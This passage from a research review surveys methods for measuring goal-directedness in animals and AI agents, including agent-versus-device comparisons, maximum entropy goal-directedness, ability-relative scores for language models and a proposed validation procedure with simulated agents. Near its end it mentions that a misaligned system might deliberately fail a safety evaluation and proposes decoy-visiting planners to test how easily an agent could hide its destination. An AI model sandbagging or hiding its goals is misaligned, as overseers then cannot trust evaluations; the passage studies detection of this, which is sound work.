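where $T$ is the number of trials so far and $t$ is how often the player has used the element. After 100 trials, an unused element scores 2.1 and one used 20 times scores 0.47. The other property was empowerment, an estimate of how many further discoveries an element makes possible. "Human" leads to 83 new elements and "alien" to only one.

People found 42 elements on average in 500 trials and favoured elements with high empowerment. GPT-4o found 35 and gave empowerment almost no weight, while OpenAI's o1 found 177 and gave it more weight than people did. Both models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The method shows which properties guided the choices, which distance could not reveal in the membrane search. But it can't show where a preference came from. Recipes for the game are easy to find online, and a model that remembered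 them would also seem to prefer elements that lead to many discoveries.

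## Checking the tests on agents whose goals are known

An observer can't count how often a test is wrong without knowing what the animal or agent was pursuing. Researchers can avoid this problem by building artificial agents with a known goal or no goal at all. They have also developed measures of goal-directedness specifically for artificial agents. These measures need more information than most movement tests, but each is based on an explicit definition of pursuing a goal.

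### Explaining a path by a rule or by a goal

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) compare two explanations of the same path. Either the system is a device that follows a fixed rule, such as "turn right at a wall", or it is an agent that moves toward a goal. They tried this in a small grid world with walls and four coloured balloons. A device's rule sets the probability of each move from the kind of cell in front of the system and the direction of its last move. An agent has one of the balloons as its goal and takes a best move toward it with some fixed probability.

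If both explanations are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{path}) = \frac{P(\text{path}\mid\text{agent})}{P(\text{path}\mid\text{agent}) + P(\text{path}\mid\text{device})}$$

The table shows how well each explanation predicted six paths, as the negative natural logarithm of the path's probability. Lower numbers are better.

| Path | Device | Agent | Probability of an agent |
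|---|---|---|---|
| Circling for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | below 1% |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | below 1% |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | above 99% |
| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | above 99% |
| Heading for one balloon, then another | 64.5 | 30.3 | above 99% |
| 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | 8% |

The fourth path was nearly twice as long as necessary, but the goal still explained it better than any simple rule. For the fifth, the researchers used a version of the agent explanation that allows occasional changes of goal. Without those changes, the agent explanation's figure was 92.1, and the device explanation would have been the better fit.

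One possible device rule is to keep going in the last direction most of the time, which is a correlated random walk on a grid. The comparison therefore allows for persistence, as a good movement test should. But it doesn't allow for some other reflexes, such as turning more often for 50 steps after a reward. A rule based only on the last move and the cell ahead can't produce this behavior, because it can't count the steps.

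For the random path, a model that gives all four moves equal probability would score 138.6, better than either explanation. The formula compares only those two explanations, so an observer could miss that a third fits better.

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that this approach considers only what a system actually does. Their example is a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. Its behaviour is ideal for reducing the flow of water, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. They instead define agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions had different effects.

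### Predicting moves better than chance

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better a proposed goal predicts a system's choices than random guessing does. They describe the goal with a utility function $U$, which gives each outcome a number. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \left(\ln \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t) - \ln \frac{1}{|A|}\right)\right]$$

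Here $\pi$ is the system's policy, $a_t$ is the action it takes in situation $s_t$, and $|A|$ is the number of actions available. $\pi_\beta$ is the behaviour expected from a system that pursues $U$ with competence $\beta$ and is otherwise as random as possible. For a single decision, such a system chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{\beta U}$. For a series of decisions, the exponent uses a value that accounts for later moves instead of $U$.

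Suppose a mouse can go left or right and moves toward the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting $\pi_\beta$ also moves toward the cheese 80% of the time, so the score is $0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.2\ln 0.2 - \ln 0.5 = 0.19$. A mouse that always moves toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is equally predictable from where the cheese is. MacDermott and colleagues note that a minus sign could mark such cases.

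The formula for $\pi_\beta$ has the same form as a step-selection model, with the value of an outcome in place of the reduction in distance. But the baseline is a simple random walk, so persistence can inflate the score of a single path. Suppose an agent goes straight east for ten moves and reaches a candidate goal there. If utility is higher the sooner the agent reaches the goal, this path gets the maximum score of $10\ln 4 = 13.9$. A simple random walker would take it about once in a million attempts, but a walker that starts in a random direction and repeats its last move 90% of the time would take it about once in ten attempts. Averaging over many starting points would reduce this problem.

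MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff along one edge and wind that sometimes blew the agent toward it. As they made a good policy more random, its score fell toward zero. In a second test, they enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four. Scores for the true goal fell because more policies could reach it by accident.

They also had a computer search for the utility function that best predicted the agent's moves. This score stayed high even with the larger goal, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares, which a narrower goal predicted better. An observer who relied on the best-fitting goal would therefore have thought the agent's goal was more specific than it was.

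### Allowing for ability

Both methods allow for an imperfect agent, but they can't show whether its mistakes come from weak ability or a lack of effort. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, address this by measuring ability separately. They define goal-directedness as

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{R_{\text{actual}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{able}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

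where $R_{\text{actual}}$ is the agent's average result, $R_{\text{random}}$ is the result of acting at random, and $R_{\text{able}}$ is the best result the agent could achieve with its abilities. In one task, a language model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. If random choice gives 15 centimetres, the model's abilities would allow 17 and it reaches 16.5, its score is 0.75.

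To estimate $R_{\text{able}}$, the researchers tested each part of the task alone. In one part, models could measure a block as often as they liked, with a typical error of 10% per reading. All eight models took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Most models therefore fell short of what they could have achieved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both now old, came closest to a full score. Telling one model to "really go for it" narrowed the gap but did not close it.

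A similar approach could help with the language model that Arghal and colleagues tested, whose moves got worse as the grids grew. A researcher could test separately how well the model reads a map and how well it plans on a correct one, then calculate how well it should perform at both together. This method is weak because it assumes that agents try harder on small tasks. If a model also made little effort on the separate parts, it would appear less able than it is and could get a full score for a poor result.

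### A classifier that failed a known case

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, trained classifiers on policies whose origins they knew. Some were random, and others were near-optimal for a randomly generated reward function. If a classifier gives a probability $p$ that a policy belongs to the second group, the policy's goal-directedness is $p/(1-p)$, so a probability of 0.8 gives a score of 4. Another version compares policies trained on ordinary rewards with policies trained on sparse rewards, which are given in only a few situations and should require looking further ahead.

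In simulated worlds with ten states, the most useful clue was whether a policy stayed where it was. Policies with high ratings stayed put less often and kept more states within reach. This clue could mislead someone observing movement, because a persistent random walker also keeps moving.

The researchers then trained classifiers on policies for a simulated taxi with 500 possible states. To create policies that should rate lower, they changed 70 to 80 choices in trained policies so that the taxi got stuck in loops, but the ratings stayed about the same. Xu and Rivera report this failure and say that good test cases are hard to find. The other taxi tests were inconclusive, but this one revealed a problem because the researchers knew roughly what the answer should be.

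They also applied the idea to the language model LLaMA-2-7B. They trained some copies on every token (a word or piece of a word) in a set of maths solutions, and others on only one or ten random tokens per solution, as a rough equivalent of sparse reward. A classifier using the models' internal activity could still distinguish the groups after training on different maths problems. The classifier therefore detects something about how a model was trained, but it is not clear that this has anything to do with goals.

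### What each method needs

| Method | Candidate goal | Record of the agent | Knowledge of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lévy fit or first-passage time | None | Positions, with times for first-passage time | None, though walls and terrain help to interpret the result |
| Step-selection model | A place | Positions | Which steps were possible |
| Agent-versus-device comparison | A list of possible goals | Moves and what the agent could see | Enough to find the best moves toward each goal |
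| Maximum entropy goal-directedness | A utility function, or a family of them | The policy, or many complete records of situations and actions | The ability to try other policies in the same world |
| Classifier trained on sampled policies | None, but a range of reward functions | The policy or the network's activity | The ability to train many other policies |
| Score relative to ability | The goal stated in the prompt | Results on the whole task and its parts | A way to calculate the best result from the parts |

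Movement tests are most useful when an observer has only the agent's positions, as when the agent belongs to someone else. An observer with full access to an artificial agent has little reason to rely on these tests alone. A step-selection model already uses much of the same information as MEG.

All of these methods require the observer to choose what to look for. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any deterministic policy gets the maximum score if its own actions can count as the "goal". A low score can also mean only that the observer measured the wrong variables. Everitt and colleagues test only for the goal in the prompt, so a model secretly pursuing something else would appear less goal-directed.

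### Which objections also apply to movement tests

Rajcic and Søgaard aim their objections at these formal measures, but several also apply to movement tests.

MacDermott and colleagues proved that a system always scores zero for a goal it can't affect, such as a mouse getting cheese when there is none. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest score any behaviour could get in that situation, so it doesn't show that the mouse has no interest in cheese. A step-selection model has the same limitation in a world where every step leaves the agent equally far from the goal.

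Another objection is that part of a goal may lie outside the agent. A mouse that has learned to look for something yellow may reliably reach cheese without representing it as cheese. Every movement test would identify the cheese as the goal. An observer could not tell from the original paths alone whether the mouse was looking for cheese or for something yellow, but an experimenter could find out by adding a yellow block.

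Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice that smell the same cheese and watch each other. A mouse that moves away from the cheese may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell. Finding each mouse's best strategy quickly becomes impractical as the number of possible decisions grows. A movement test doesn't require that calculation, but a bluff would still count as evidence that the mouse isn't seeking the cheese.

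Different networks can pursue the same goal in different ways, so a signal in one may mean nothing in another. This objection applies only to methods that look inside the agent, and not to movement tests, which don't depend on how an agent works. To illustrate the problem, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and tried to identify each network's task from its weights. Their classifiers did no better than chance. This doesn't directly refute Xu and Rivera, who used activity rather than weights in their language-model test.

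These arguments are reasons not to treat a score as proof of an inner goal, but researchers can still measure how often a test is wrong. If "has this goal" means that the agent will go to a certain place even after someone moves its starting point or blocks its usual route, then a test result is a prediction that researchers can check.

### A proposed validation procedure

The procedure described here is a proposal, not an established method. It begins with five agents, each moving on a grid where it can see only nearby cells:

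| Agent | How it moves | Heads for a target in view? | Heads for a target out of view? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent random walker | Usually repeats its last direction | No | No |
| Lévy walker | Draws run lengths from a power law with an exponent of 2 | No | No |
| Reflex searcher | Turns more often for 50 steps after a reward | No | No |
| Trained agent without memory | Chooses each move from what it can currently see | Probably | No |
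| Planner | Follows the shortest route on a stored map to an assigned goal | Yes | Yes |

The second agent is a true positive for the claim that its path is a Lévy walk, but a negative for the claim that it is heading for a particular place. The researcher therefore has to write down what a positive result would mean for each test before running it.

The trained agent is the only one for which the correct answer is uncertain, because its developers choose the reward but not what it learns. If the target was always in the upper right corner during training, the agent may have learned to go up and right, and would then seem to head for targets it can't see. Varying the target's position during training makes this unlikely, and experiments on the finished agent can confirm that it didn't happen.

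Apart from their goals, the agents should also differ as little as possible. If the planner walks in long straight lines and the random walker turns at every other step, almost any statistic will separate them. Giving the random walker the planner's distribution of turns makes the comparison much harder and more informative. Testing versions of the planner that make 10%, 30% or 50% of their moves at random should also show how quickly a test stops detecting the goal as the agent becomes less competent.

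Before generating the test data, the researcher fixes the recording interval, the rule for turns, the radii, the null model, the threshold for a positive result and the list of candidate goals. Reporting whichever of several statistics is positive would raise the false-positive rate. With five independent tests that each have a 5% false-positive rate, 23% of aimless agents would test positive on at least one. Any tuning should use separate runs, preferably without one of the agent types, so that the final test includes a type not used in tuning.

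Each agent then runs on maps that are, say, 15, 50 and 200 cells across, with records of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 moves. When the planner reaches its goal, it starts again from a random position, so a long record contains many trips. Testing the five basic agents with 200 runs for each combination of agent, map size and record length takes 9,000 runs, which is feasible for simple simulated agents. If a test's true false-positive rate is 5%, 200 runs will usually give an estimate between 2% and 8%.

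The researcher reports false positives separately for each agent without the goal, and false negatives for each version of the planner, because an average could hide the most important failures. A test that wrongly flags 2% of Lévy walkers and 38% of persistent walkers has an average false-positive rate of 20% if the two are equally common, but would be almost useless for agents that tend to keep going straight. Results for different map sizes and record lengths would show where a test stops working, for example because walls cut off the long runs that a Lévy fit needs.

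Some planners should have a goal that is not on the observer's list, to show how often a test misses an unexpected goal or attributes the wrong one. Arghal and colleagues note that a system with misaligned goals might deliberately fail a safety evaluation. A planner that sometimes visits a decoy first would give a rough idea of how easily an agent could hide its destination. A test that works on these simple agents may still fail on a language model, which may move in ways that none of them do.

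### Changing the world and predicting the path

Even with a perfect record of an agent's past behaviour, an observer may not be able to predict what the agent will do when its environment changes. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) proved this in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* for agents that choose the best action according to an internal model of the world. They assume that the model correctly predicts the effects of the agent's actions in the setting where the observer watched it.

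One example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. Two internal models can predict the same results for both treatments in ordinary patients. If a second drug then holds every patient's blood pressure at a fixed level, one model predicts better results from the first treatment and the other from the second. The observer can calculate that the system's preference for the second treatment lies between −0.4 and 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1, so the observer can't tell which treatment it prefers. In other cases, the calculation can rule out some actions.

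Likewise, an agent that always reaches its goal through the same corridor gives no sign of whether it knows another route. The validation procedure should therefore also include experiments, with a written prediction for each agent. The two random walkers should not respond to any of these changes, except by bumping into new barriers. The other three should respond differently:

| Change | Reflex searcher | Trained agent without memory | Planner told of the change |
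|---|---|---|---|
| Move the goal out of view | Searches near the new place only after finding it by chance | Approaches the new place only once it comes into view | Sets out for the new place at once |
| Remove the goal | Never starts a local search there | Passes the old place without stopping | Stops travelling to the old place |
| Block the shortest route | Turns away from the barrier without preferring a way around | May get stuck if it can see the goal behind the barrier | Takes the next-shortest route |
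| Make the goal worthless | Stops searching after visits, if only reward triggers the search | Keeps approaching until it has further training | Stops travelling to the goal |

Moving the goal in a simulation is equivalent to setting up feeding sites for capuchins, as Janson did, and it allows a simple test. For each trial, the researcher can place the goal in one of four corners at random, tell the agent which corner without showing it the goal, and record which corner the agent reaches first. An aimless agent will reach the right corner first in a quarter of trials on average, however persistent its walk is. It would do so in 10 or more of 20 trials only 1.4% of the time. Because the corner is chosen at random, the test doesn't need a random-walk null model, so the result doesn't depend on the researcher choosing the right one.

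The test result depends on what the agent knows. Kenton and colleagues describe a mouse on ice that moves in its chosen direction 75% of the time and slips the other way 25%. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so choosing right gets the cheese 70% of the time ($0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1$) and choosing left gets it 30%. If the cheese is later placed mostly on the left, a mouse that learns of the change should choose left. A mouse that doesn't know about it will keep choosing right, and its failure to adapt is not evidence about its goal.

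Making each change both with and without telling the agent gives two kinds of evidence. A planner with an outdated map will travel to the old, now empty location, just as honeybees return to where a feeder used to be. This is evidence that the planner stored the location. When it receives the new map, it changes course, which is evidence that it was going there because of what the location had contained.

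Many reinforcement learners can't show the second effect because their policies are frozen after training. Kenton and colleagues conclude that such a policy is generally not an agent by their definition, but that the policy and its training process together are. This seems too strict for agents that can learn during a run through their internal state or written context. With a frozen policy, the researcher can sometimes lower a goal's value by changing something the policy already responds to. For example, ForageWorld agents must maintain their food level, so the researcher could fill their stores and see whether they still travel to food.

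Making a goal worthless is an established way to separate habits from goal-directed actions in people and animals, since habits are relatively insensitive to the value of their outcome. The test has to come before the agent repeatedly experiences the worthless outcome. Otherwise, a habit could fade through trial and error and be mistaken for a goal-directed action.

A control condition should change something irrelevant, such as the position of an object the agent has no reason to visit. Any change in the map may alter a language model's moves, so a response to moving the goal is little evidence that the agent is pursuing it if moving the irrelevant object has the same effect. Reflections and rotations like those Arghal and colleagues used serve a similar purpose, because they alter the map without making it harder.

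Researchers can also disturb the agent instead of the goal. Everitt and colleagues did this in one of their tasks by replacing 20% of the models' actions with random ones and sometimes inserting unrelated text from Wikipedia. On a grid, researchers could similarly move the agent several cells off its route. A planner should head for the goal from its new position, while an agent that has memorised a sequence of turns will continue the sequence and end up in the wrong place.

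*Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a test by Chiappetta and Mahari that also includes attempts to redirect a system. Its scale for purpose starts with purely reactive behaviour, followed by systems that can restate a goal but are easy to redirect. Resistance to redirection is an ambiguous sign, however, because a language model that drops its goal when its user asks may be doing what its developers intended.

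### How many positive results would be right

A test's error rates don't directly give the chance that a positive result is correct. That also depends on how common the goal is among the agents tested. Suppose 10% of agents have the goal, the test detects 80% of those (its sensitivity), and it wrongly flags 20% of the others. Among 1,000 agents, it would give these results:

| | Has the goal | Does not have it | Total |
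|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 80 | 180 | 260 |
| Negative | 20 | 720 | 740 |

Only 80 of the 260 positive results (31%) are right. Negative results are more reliable, since only 20 of the 740 agents that test negative (2.7%) have the goal. The test could help choose which agents to examine more closely, but it could not establish that any one of them has the goal. Lowering the false-positive rate from 20% to 5% would make 64% of positive results right. If 1% of agents had the goal instead of 10%, only 4% of the original test's positive results would be right.

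Orseau and colleagues' formula assumes that agents and devices are equally common. In the example, an agent with the goal is four times as likely to produce a positive result as an agent without it. A positive result therefore implies an 80% chance that the agent has the goal if half of all agents have it, but a 31% chance if only 10% do. An observer looking for a rare goal should replace the equal starting probabilities with a realistic estimate.

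A second test with the same error rates would raise the figure from 31% to 64% if its errors were independent of the first test's. Two statistics from the same path rarely meet that condition, because a persistent walk that happens to pass near the candidate goal can produce a false positive in both. An experiment in which the researcher moves the goal at random comes much closer to meeting it, because a coincidence in the first path doesn't affect where the goal is moved next.
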